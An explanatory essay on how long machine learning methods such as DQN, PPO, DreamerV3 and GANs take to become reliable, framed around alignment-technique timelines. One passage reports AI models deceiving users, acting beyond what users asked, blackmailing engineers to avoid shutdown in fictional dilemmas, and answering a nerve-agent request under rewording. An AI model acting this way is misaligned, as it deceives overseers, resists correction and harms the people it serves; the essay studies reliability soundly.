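# How long new machine learning methods take to become reliable after invention

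## What does it mean for a machine learning method to become reliable?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A new method usually works first for its inventors, on problems they picked and with settings they found by trial and error. Other people may need years before they can apply it to their own problems and expect it to work.

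The length of that delay matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Many alignment techniques are themselves machine learning methods, so they probably also work only sometimes at first. Suppose a new technique needs five years of debugging, and no amount of money or staff can reduce that to one. Then somebody has to invent it at least five years before the AI system that depends on it. If six months are enough, researchers can wait to see the system before looking for a technique. The histories of earlier methods are the obvious evidence on which case is more likely, but people have meant quite different things by "it works".

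### How training works

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. To train one, engineers run examples through the formula and compute the loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the desired ones. They then compute the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The computer moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the whole thing thousands or millions of times. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, writes one such step as

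W − η g(W)

where W stands for all the parameters, g(W) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

The learning rate and the size of the network are hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training rather than values the network learns. Training also involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so the same recipe produces different networks with different seeds. A training run is one complete execution of the recipe, from the starting values to the finished network.

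### How training fails

The most basic failure is divergence, where the steps overshoot and the loss grows. This can happen even in a network with a single parameter w and a loss of w². The gradient is 2w, so each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, the factor is 0.8 and w shrinks towards zero, where the loss is lowest. With η at 1.1, the factor is −1.2, so w changes sign and grows in magnitude by a fifth at every step.

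In this toy case, the border between good and bad learning rates lies at exactly 1. In real networks, the border is more complicated. Sohl-Dickstein trained a tiny network of 272 parameters on grids of 4,096 by 4,096 pairs of learning rates and mapped which runs converged. The border was a fractal, with new detail appearing at every level of zoom across more than ten factors of ten in scale. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on the transformer networks behind language models, reports that those borders have dimensions of 1.17 to 1.98 (a smooth curve has dimension 1, a filled area 2). This detail matters little far from the border, but Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best-performing settings typically sit close to it. An inventor who tunes heavily for a strong headline result may therefore end up with settings that fail when someone else changes them slightly.

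Silent bugs are worse than divergence because they are harder to see. An ordinary program often stops with an error message when it has a mistake, but a network tends to learn even when its training code is wrong. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes a programmer who mirrors some training images and forgets to swap the labels to match. The network can learn to detect the mirrored images and swap its answers for them, so it still performs well, but not as well as it should.

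Such bugs are common even at large companies. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports 61 problems in the training of five released models across three software frameworks, 32 of them silent. In one silent case, the loading code had swapped rows and columns in some of a model's weight matrices. The matrices were square, so shape checks didn't catch the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of the correct 1.48, and the loss then fell as it normally does. Karpathy's guide recommends checking the starting loss to catch such errors. For example, an untrained classifier with ten classes should start at −log(1/10), about 2.3. In another case, the code left the marker that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model wasn't trained when to stop. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that had passed the system's own checks for stable training.

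Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors from bug reports, forums and industrial write-ups. One occurred while training BLOOM-176B, a language model that needed 384 processors for three and a half months. Copies of some weights, which should have stayed identical across processors, drifted apart for 10 days while the loss looked normal. Only about a third of the 88 errors came from the user's own code. Another third came from the training framework, and most of the rest came from compilers, hardware and mathematical routines. *torchtest2* (2026) also reports, from a smaller sample, that six of nine silent bugs lay outside the model, for instance in how data was shuffled or accuracy calculated. Both collections contain only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably understate the problem.

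When an outside team gets a poor score with a new method, the method may be fragile or the team's code may be wrong, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. This makes it hard to date the method's progress.

A training run can also produce a model that scores well on the usual test but fails on other examples of the same task. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes training BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Many of the networks seem to have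 learned to answer yes when the two sentences share their words. This shortcut usually gives the right answer on the training data, and the usual test came from the same source, so the difference between the networks didn't show up there.

### Five dates for one method

Since "it works" can mean many things, each method's history should include more than one date. The table defines five milestones and applies them to a hypothetical method for training warehouse robots.

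| Milestone | What has to happen | Invented method | Time since introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The first public paper describes the method in recognisable form | January 2010 | – |
| Working demonstration | Anyone, inventor or not, first shows the method doing something valuable | June 2011 | 1 year 5 months |
| Independent reproduction | A team without the inventors' help first obtains the main result | March 2012 | 2 years 2 months |
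| Dependable default | Someone publishes a recipe that a competent outside team can apply to a new task and expect to work in nearly every run without special tuning | January 2016 | 6 years |
| Explanation | Someone gives a tested account of why the method works and when it fails | Not by January 2020 | More than 10 years |

How long the method took to become reliable depends on who is answering. The inventors can truthfully say seventeen months, a warehouse company that wants to buy robots will say six years, and a theorist will say that it is not reliable yet. The theorist's row is censored, meaning that the event has not happened and only a minimum duration is known. The answer also depends on the starting point. The method took four years and seven months to go from working demonstration to dependable default, which is the better figure for someone who ignores new methods until they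 do something useful.

Researchers do not agree on what independent reproduction means, though it sounds the most clear-cut of the five. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (Afzaal, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists several rival definitions, from rerunning the original code to reaching the same conclusion by separate work. The milestone in the table falls between these and requires a separate team to get the same main result in a closely matched study. Rerunning the inventors' code is weaker evidence, because it repeats any hidden bug or lucky setting. The results need not match exactly, since library versions and even the rounding errors of parallel processors can make two runs differ. The practical test is whether several runs by one team give results similar to several runs by the other.

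The dependable default is much harder to reach, and one success does not establish it. A recipe that fails in one run out of ten still has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The recipe also has to be written down. Google's *deep learning tuning playbook* describes a "vast gulf" between the results of experts and those of less skilled people who use superficially similar methods. It adds that people rarely document the recipes they actually use, partly because papers leave out the process behind a result to present a cleaner story. A default can also stop working. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 28 appeared in parts specific to a new model, such as an unusual attention mechanism, so a recipe that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's. The milestone therefore marks the first date on which outsiders could rely on a method, but does not guarantee that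 they always can.

An explanation of why a method works may come long after the method is in wide use, or never. In a 2024 lecture on practical deep learning, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker called the field's history "a little bit of a triumph of the practitioners" over academics and theorists. Many products can do without an explanation. But people learn where an unexplained method fails by using it there, which is a poor way to find the limits of a method meant to keep a powerful AI system in check.

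### Reliable training and reliable outcomes

Reliable training means that the run succeeds, while a reliable outcome means that the trained system behaves as its developers want, including in situations they did not test. The five milestones can hide this distinction. In McCoy's 100 runs, training was reliable because every run finished and scored about 84%. The outcome was still unreliable, since the finished networks behaved very differently on a simple question about who visited whom.

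Whether an alignment method is reliable depends on how the trained model behaves. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was trained and ready for an October launch, because of its behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception, and that it also went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls an earlier Anthropic study in which models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

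Results can also vary by chance. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a paper on a small Turkish language model, reports three training runs that used the same recipe and data. On a 50-trial test of how the model handles questions about its identity, the three versions failed 3, 9 and 18 times. The paper also reports that the developers had put their exact test questions into the training data. The model refused a request for instructions on making a nerve agent when it was worded one way, but answered when it was worded another way.

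Larger models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds diverge partway through training and then slowly reconverge, with larger models reconverging faster and the smaller ones never doing so. This is mildly reassuring, but the study measured the average difference between the models' word predictions, which would barely reflect an action that a model takes once in ten thousand conversations.

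Rare failures also take many trials to rule out. If a model passes 50 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which is far too high for a system that handles millions of requests. So for an alignment technique, "works in nearly every run" has to refer to the behaviour of the finished system, which takes a lot of testing to establish. Where an older method had a score that its users cared about, such as points in a game, the time it took to reach a dependable default probably underestimates how long an alignment technique will take.

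### Serial time and reference classes

Dates alone do not show whether a delay could have been shorter. The invented robot method may have taken six years because few people worked on it, or because each improvement had to wait for the one before. Serial time is calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another, which extra workers cannot shorten. Nate Soares argues in *a note about differential technological development* that some alignment research is serial in this sense. A commenter on the essay gives the standard example of pregnancy, where nine women can have nine babies in nine months but not one baby in one month.

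Some machine learning work can be done in parallel, and some has to be done in sequence. A team with enough computers can try a hundred learning rates at once. But if each experiment takes three months and its design depends on the result of the last, four experiments take a year, even if more people join the team.

Serial steps can still get faster. Wen and colleagues cite a production platform where engineers needed 34.7 hours on average to diagnose an escalated training failure, partly serial work because each guess tends to depend on the last test. With their own tools, they reproduced a memory fault from an eight-machine run on a single machine in about three minutes. The quicker test saved time that a larger team might not have saved, so a serial delay from ten years ago may be shorter today.

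Forecasting from past delays requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. Someone who plans a kitchen renovation by adding up the days for each step will probably leave out problems such as a late delivery or a rotten floorboard. The total time the neighbours' renovations took already includes such surprises. Forecasters like to start from a record like this and then adjust for how the new case differs.

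The weak point is the choice of cases. Deep reinforcement learning, generative adversarial networks, batch normalization, transformers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning models are all documented well enough to date their delays, but they are also all famous. A method that never became dependable is less likely to have a well-known history, so a sample of famous methods will tend to make the wait look shorter than it usually is.

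## Has deep reinforcement learning become reliable since 2013?

Deep reinforcement learning has the longest record of the six methods, about thirteen years, and researchers still disagree about how well it works. It has beaten the best human players at Go, but the same program may learn a task with one random seed and fail to learn it with another.

### How an agent learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens next. People don't supply the right answers, as they do in most machine learning. In an Atari game, the agent repeatedly receives the image on the screen, picks a joystick move and gets the change in score as its reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole game.

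A good move may bring a reward only thousands of steps later, so many methods also learn a value estimate, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, once for every step of delay. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, the value estimate or both.

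### DQN and its moving targets

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the last four screens as input and outputs a value Q(s, a) for every joystick action, which is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in situation s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes takes a random one to keep trying new things.

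Training compares each estimate with a better-informed one from a step later. Suppose the agent took action a in situation s, received reward r and reached situation s′. The target for Q(s, a) is then

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next possible actions a′, and the loss is (y − Q(s, a))². If the network predicted 8, the agent scored 1 point and the best value on the next screen is 10, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. The update moves the estimate from 8 towards 10.9.

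But the 10 is also an estimate from the same network. Every DQN update therefore shifts the targets of later updates, whereas an image classifier trains against labels that never change. If the network's estimate for one screen is too high, the error spreads to its estimates for the screens that lead there.

The training data shifts too, because the agent's own behaviour produces it. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best move is to go left, so most of its new data comes from the left-hand side. If the best move changes to going right, most of the new data comes from the right. They warn that such feedback loops can trap the network in a poor solution or make it diverge. This also helps explain why random seeds matter so much. Two reinforcement learning runs that differ slightly at the start go on to collect different experience, whereas the 100 BERT runs in McCoy's study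 trained on the same examples.

DQN uses two techniques to stabilise training. The first is a replay buffer, which stores the most recent million frames. Each update uses a random batch of 32 of them, which mixes old behaviour with new. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits this buffer with stabilising DQN's training. The second is the target network, added in the version that *Nature* published in 2015. This is a second copy of the network, which computes the targets and stays frozen for thousands of steps at a time. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes this as "slowing down the moving target".

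The 2013 deep Q-network used one set of hyperparameters for seven Atari games, and it beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would suit every game, but this meant the agent couldn't tell large rewards from small ones.

Most of these ideas were much older. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had used a similar method and a small neural network to learn to play backgammon at a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were less successful. Other researchers showed that Q-learning with neural networks could diverge, and most of the field switched to simpler linear models. Counting from 2013 therefore leaves out a long period in which the general approach existed but few people could make it work.

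### PPO and its clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that Q-learning with neural networks still "fails on many simple problems". Their alternative, PPO, adjusts the policy directly. It was a simpler successor to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. The limit matters because a policy that gets much worse then collects worse data, which makes recovery harder.

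PPO measures the change in the policy with a ratio ρ, the new probability of an action divided by the old one. It also uses an advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. The policy is then trained to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ε is a hyperparameter, typically 0.2, and "clip" forces ρ into the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action had a 10% chance and went better than expected, raising its chance improves the objective until it reaches 12%, and going further gains nothing. For an action that went badly, the gain stops at 8%. Taking the minimum means that the clipping never hides a change that makes things worse.

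Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robots, using three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, although a single task, HalfCheetah, brought the second score below zero. They wanted a robust method, meaning one "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning". That is close to the definition of a dependable default, but three seeds per task could hardly show whether PPO was one. PPO still became a standard method, and later a common way to train language models on human feedback.

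### Why published results were hard to trust

Two months after the PPO paper, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, as if each group were a separate published result, and the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a gap this large may be unusual among them, but papers at the time often averaged five runs or fewer.

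The choice of code mattered even more. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. They scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The implementation that scored lowest on HalfCheetah scored highest on Hopper, so a user couldn't have picked one that was best for both. PPO was also sensitive to the size of its policy network. It scored 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 33 times as much, despite the clipping.

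Practitioners were pessimistic. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) reports telling people who ask whether reinforcement learning can solve their problem that it can't, and thinks this is right at least 70% of the time. In one example, a HalfCheetah learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned to fall forward, then to backflip, and that moving upside down was then easier to learn than getting up and running. Because "Your data comes from your current policy", as Irpan puts it, an early bad habit determines what the agent can learn later. The essay deliberately collects failures, but Irpan worked in the field and wanted it to succeed.

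Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had since tackled most of these problems, citing methods that need less data, learn from human preferences or cope with new environments. These were real advances, but they came from different methods, and a newcomer with a new task still had to choose one and get it running.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine details in OpenAI's PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. For instance, the code rescaled rewards, normalised observations and lowered the learning rate during training. They then tested PPO and TRPO with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each average score.

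| Core method | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | With | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | Without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | With | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | Without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the implementation details added about 400 points to the score of either PPO or TRPO, while switching between the two methods changed it by less than 100. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO. Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO came from these details, which few people thought of as part of the method.

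Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping and kept the details. This version scored 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, close to full PPO, but did clearly worse on Walker2d. The comparison somewhat favours the unclipped version, because the researchers searched for its best combination of details but used OpenAI's standard set for PPO. Even so, for almost three years people had credited the clipping with gains that came largely from the details.

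Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, put more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. The agents learned little or nothing when the researchers picked every setting at random, so the researchers started from a good configuration and varied one group of related settings at a time. The starting weights of the policy network, which papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects. Making them smaller in the last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66%.

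This study's results were more favourable to PPO's objective, which beat five alternatives on four of the five robots. But normalising the value estimates was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but harmful on Walker2d, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend checking whether it helps. They also recommend tuning the initial randomness of the actions. The best-tested method for these tasks in 2020 therefore still included trial and error on each new task.

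Progress was also hard to measure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five Atari algorithms 100 times each on 26 games. They found that a trustworthy median on this benchmark took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 3 to 10 that papers normally reported and the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly believed were plenty. Some published rankings were probably backwards. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat another, DER, partly because CURL's developers reported its best score during training instead of its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than CURL.

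More runs would have helped, but five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games already took over 1,000 days of processor time under the standard protocol. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and gives a steadier estimate from few runs. It makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but it discards the worst runs, which matter most to someone who needs every run to work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still describes Atari scores as highly variable, often because a few runs do unusually well.

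### DreamerV3, the best case for success

The strongest candidate for a dependable default is DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, January 2023) introduced it, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Atari games. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

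Much of the design deals with one reason that older methods needed retuning, which is that rewards and observations come in very different sizes. DreamerV3 passes large numbers through a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 becomes about 6.9, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. DQN turned every positive reward into 1, which would have erased the difference.

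Another fix concerns exploration, which the training objective encourages with a bonus for varied actions. The right size for this bonus depends on how large the rewards are, so DreamerV3 divides the total reward of each sequence by the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these totals. It does this only when the spread is above 1, because very rare rewards would make the spread close to zero, and dividing by it would amplify random noise. DreamerV3 also uses a later version of DQN's target network, a slow-moving average of the value network's past parameters that keeps the value network's predictions from drifting too fast.

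Other researchers have successfully reused the settings. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) took all its hyperparameters from Hafner's paper. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) changed how the world model learns, kept nearly everything else and used one configuration for 20 robot-control tasks and 50 manipulation tasks. This is much better than what Henderson found in 2017. However, people who try the default settings and give up rarely publish their results, so the published papers may overstate how often the settings work.

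Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 reliably finds diamonds in Minecraft, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes it as succeeding only occasionally. Both may be right, because Hafner and colleagues measure the share of trained agents that ever find a diamond, and an agent can meet that standard while failing in most games. For a user who needs a diamond every time, the relevant measure is the share of games in which an agent finds one.

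### The evidence from 2026

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, with the same settings and different seeds. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs failed. At that rate, a team that tries three seeds has a 34% chance of seeing no failures.

That was one task out of 59, but wide variation was common. Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between a nearly worst run (5th percentile) and a nearly best one (95th percentile), as a share of the possible score range. On 21 tasks where every method they compared made reasonable progress, the gap averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC, another popular method. TD-MPC, which also learns a model of its environment, had the smallest average gap at 12%, but its newer version, TD-MPC2, averaged 18%. In their tests of ordinary supervised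 learning, where the data has fixed labels, the gap never exceeded 5%.

They also compared DQN with Rainbow, a 2017 method that combines several improvements to it. Four years of improvements had made the agents much better at the five Atari games tested, where Rainbow's nearly worst runs generally beat DQN's nearly best ones. But the agents were hardly more consistent, as the gap between good and bad runs was 17% for DQN and still 14% for Rainbow.

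The test put PPO at a disadvantage because each agent practised in a single copy of its environment, as a physical robot would have to, while PPO users with a simulator often run many copies at once. More importantly, Tanaka and Mahmood did not test DreamerV3, so the method with the best claim to reliability has not been evaluated on the most demanding reliability test.

A second large study examined offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience. This removes the feedback loop, because the agent's behaviour can't change its data. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of processor time. These methods should have been easy to use if the feedback loop were the only problem.

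Deep reinforcement learning algorithms still needed tuning. When Omi and colleagues tuned them instead of using published settings, the rankings changed, and IQL overtook BCQ. Hyperparameters affected the score more than the random seed did in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The search included some settings that no expert would choose, and among the best quarter of settings the two effects were about equal. An expert who already knows roughly which settings to try may therefore find these methods fairly steady, but a newcomer won't.

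Omi and colleagues suggest trying 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise. They derived default settings that carry over between datasets and reduce the search. On the Atari datasets, the best method overall copied the actions from the higher-scoring recorded games. Irpan had similarly complained in 2018 that simpler or more specialised methods often beat reinforcement learning.

### Dating the milestones

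DQN and PPO need separate dates, since PPO was partly a response to DQN's failures.

| Milestone | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | December 2013 | July 2017 |
| Working demonstration | December 2013, on Atari games | July 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games |
| Independent reproduction | By July 2016 at the latest | By May 2020 at the latest |
| Dependable default | Not yet, after 13 years | Not yet, after 9 years 5 months |
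| Explanation | Partial | Partial |

The working demonstrations came at once because the first papers already contained strong results, though only on games and simulations. The reproduction dates are upper limits, and the first reproductions probably came earlier. For DQN, Hosu and Rebedea trained a similar network from raw pixels in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), but they used two harder games and took starting points from human play, so their experiment does not closely match the original. For PPO, Engstrom and colleagues got scores near OpenAI's on the two robots they had comparison figures for, after copying undocumented details from OpenAI's code.

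Deep reinforcement learning probably does not have a dependable default method yet, which makes this a censored case. PPO fails too often with fixed settings, and the offline methods need a search over settings. DreamerV3 might qualify for the kinds of simulated task it was built for. If a test with 100 runs per task confirmed this, the date would be January 2023, just over nine years after DQN. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and success in simulators would not show whether the method works on a physical robot or a new business problem.

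Researchers can explain some causes of failure, such as moving targets and shifting data, and experiments have shown which code details matter on common tasks. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds no general guarantee that these algorithms reach the best policy once a problem is too large for a simple table of values. The survey adds that theory is often years behind practice, and that an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign.

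Many users can tolerate failed runs. If 30% of runs fail independently, the chance that five in a row all fail is about 0.2%, so a team with a simulator can train five agents and keep the best one. This only works if the team has a score that identifies the good agent, and users of an alignment technique may not have one.

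## How long did generative adversarial networks take?

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, learn to produce new images that resemble a collection of real ones. They appeared six months after the deep Q-network and shared its main problem, which is that the target they learn from changes during training. Researchers needed at least five and a half years, and perhaps more than ten, to find a recipe that outsiders could rely on. By the end of that longer period, a different method had overtaken GANs.

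### Two networks and one objective

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two networks at once. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other.

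Both networks train on the same quantity:

V = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first average runs over real images x and the second over random inputs z. Updates to the discriminator raise V and updates to the generator lower it. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. If the generated images are good enough that the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, V falls to −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator, and that it reaches it only when it matches the real images' distribution exactly. They also proved that training reaches this point, assuming networks with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before every generator update.

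The 2014 paper already included a fix for one training problem. Early in training, the generated images are obviously fake, so D(G(z)), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated image is real, is close to 0. At that point, log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes when the generator does. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which is now called the non-saturating loss. When D(G(z)) is 0.01, this makes the gradient that reaches the generator 99 times as large.

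GAN training fails in two typical ways. In non-convergence, the two networks keep changing in response to each other and never reach a stable state. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image. A mode is a cluster of similar examples, such as all the handwritten sevens in a set of digits. If the discriminator currently rates one seven as real, the generator's updates push more and more of its random inputs towards that seven. Goodfellow and colleagues knew about mode collapse in 2014 and called it "the Helvetica scenario".

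Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why such failures are hard to avoid. Each network's loss depends on the other network's parameters, which its own updates cannot change. In ordinary training, a small enough step downhill lowers the loss, but in a GAN a step that helps one network usually hurts the other, so no single quantity is guaranteed to improve.

### Why training can go round in circles

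The clearest account of non-convergence uses a GAN with one parameter per network. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, suppose that every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator outputs ψx for an input x. Both parameters should end at 0. With the original loss and very small steps, they change near that solution at the rates

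dθ/dt = −ψ/2 and dψ/dt = θ/2

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. A positive θ makes ψ grow, and a positive ψ pushes θ down. By the time θ reaches 0, where it should stop, ψ is at its largest, so θ carries on to −1. Then the same thing happens in reverse. The sum θ² + ψ² never changes, so the two parameters move round a circle forever.

Such motion can be described with eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the rates of change. The real part of an eigenvalue determines how fast the distance to the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast the parameters rotate around it. Here the eigenvalues are 0.5i and −0.5i, which have no real part, so the distance stays the same. Real training is slightly worse because it takes steps of finite size. If both networks update at the same moment with learning rate h, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²/4). With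 h = 0.1, the parameters end up about 3.5 times as far away after 1,000 steps. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

Mescheder and colleagues' remedy, called R1, is a penalty on the discriminator's slope at the real data. The slope in this example is ψ, and the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ is a hyperparameter. The second rate becomes dψ/dt = θ/2 − γψ, and the eigenvalues become

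−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

With γ = 0.6, the eigenvalues are −0.3 ± 0.4i. The negative real part makes the parameters spiral into the solution instead of circling it. In tests on real images, including all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Mescheder and colleagues found that training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while R1 kept training stable.

"Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" (2018) proved that GANs trained with certain gradient penalties converge, but only when training starts close to the solution, and a new network starts far from it. The paper also gave a toy example in which standard GAN training fails to converge, but the real data in that example sits at a single point. Earlier work had proved that GANs converge locally when the data spreads over the whole space. Natural images are probably more like the toy example, because they fill only a thin slice of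 all possible pixel patterns.

### Repairs from 2015 to 2017

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) call the small images produced by the first GANs "noisy and incomprehensible" in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. After a long search, they found a family of networks, DCGAN, that trained stably in most settings and generated plausible images of bedrooms at 64 by 64 pixels. A simple classifier using features from DCGAN's discriminator also set a record on photographs of house numbers with only 1,000 labelled examples.

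DCGAN depended on five network design rules and on specific training settings. The usual learning rate of 0.001 was too high, so Radford and colleagues used 0.0002. They also lowered momentum, which controls how far past gradients carry over into each step, from the usual 0.9 to 0.5 because the higher value made training oscillate. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, helped deep generators start learning but caused instability when applied to every layer. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) reports that standard GAN training failed on several networks that broke the DCGAN rules, for instance by leaving out batch normalization.

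Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, blamed GANs' unreliable training on how the original loss measures the difference between real and generated data. In their example, the real data lies on one vertical line and the generated data on another, a distance θ away. The original measure equals log 2 for every θ except 0, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the generated line. They replaced it with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the probability in one distribution to match the other, which here is |θ|.

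This change also gave GANs a loss that fell as the images improved. With the standard loss, researchers had to look at the images to tell whether a run was going well. Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in their experiments, although training sometimes became unstable with momentum or a high learning rate. The method needs a discriminator whose output never changes too steeply, and they enforced this by clipping every weight to a small range. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit and asked others to find a better one.

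Three months later, *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), by a team that included Arjovsky, replaced the clipping with a penalty that keeps the discriminator's slope near 1. The team then came close to testing whether the method was a dependable default. They trained each of 200 random variations on DCGAN with the standard loss and with their own, and counted how many reached various Inception scores. This score uses an image classifier to check that pictures are recognisable and varied, and higher is better. The original DCGAN design scored 7.24.

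| Minimum Inception score | Standard loss | Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| 5 | 42 of 200 | 189 of 200 |
| 7 | 6 of 200 | 109 of 200 |

This was a large improvement, but whether the new recipe was dependable depends on how good its results had to be. It almost always produced something reasonable, but it came close to DCGAN's quality only about half the time. Gulrajani and colleagues also say they chose the set of networks to demonstrate a regime where their method succeeds.

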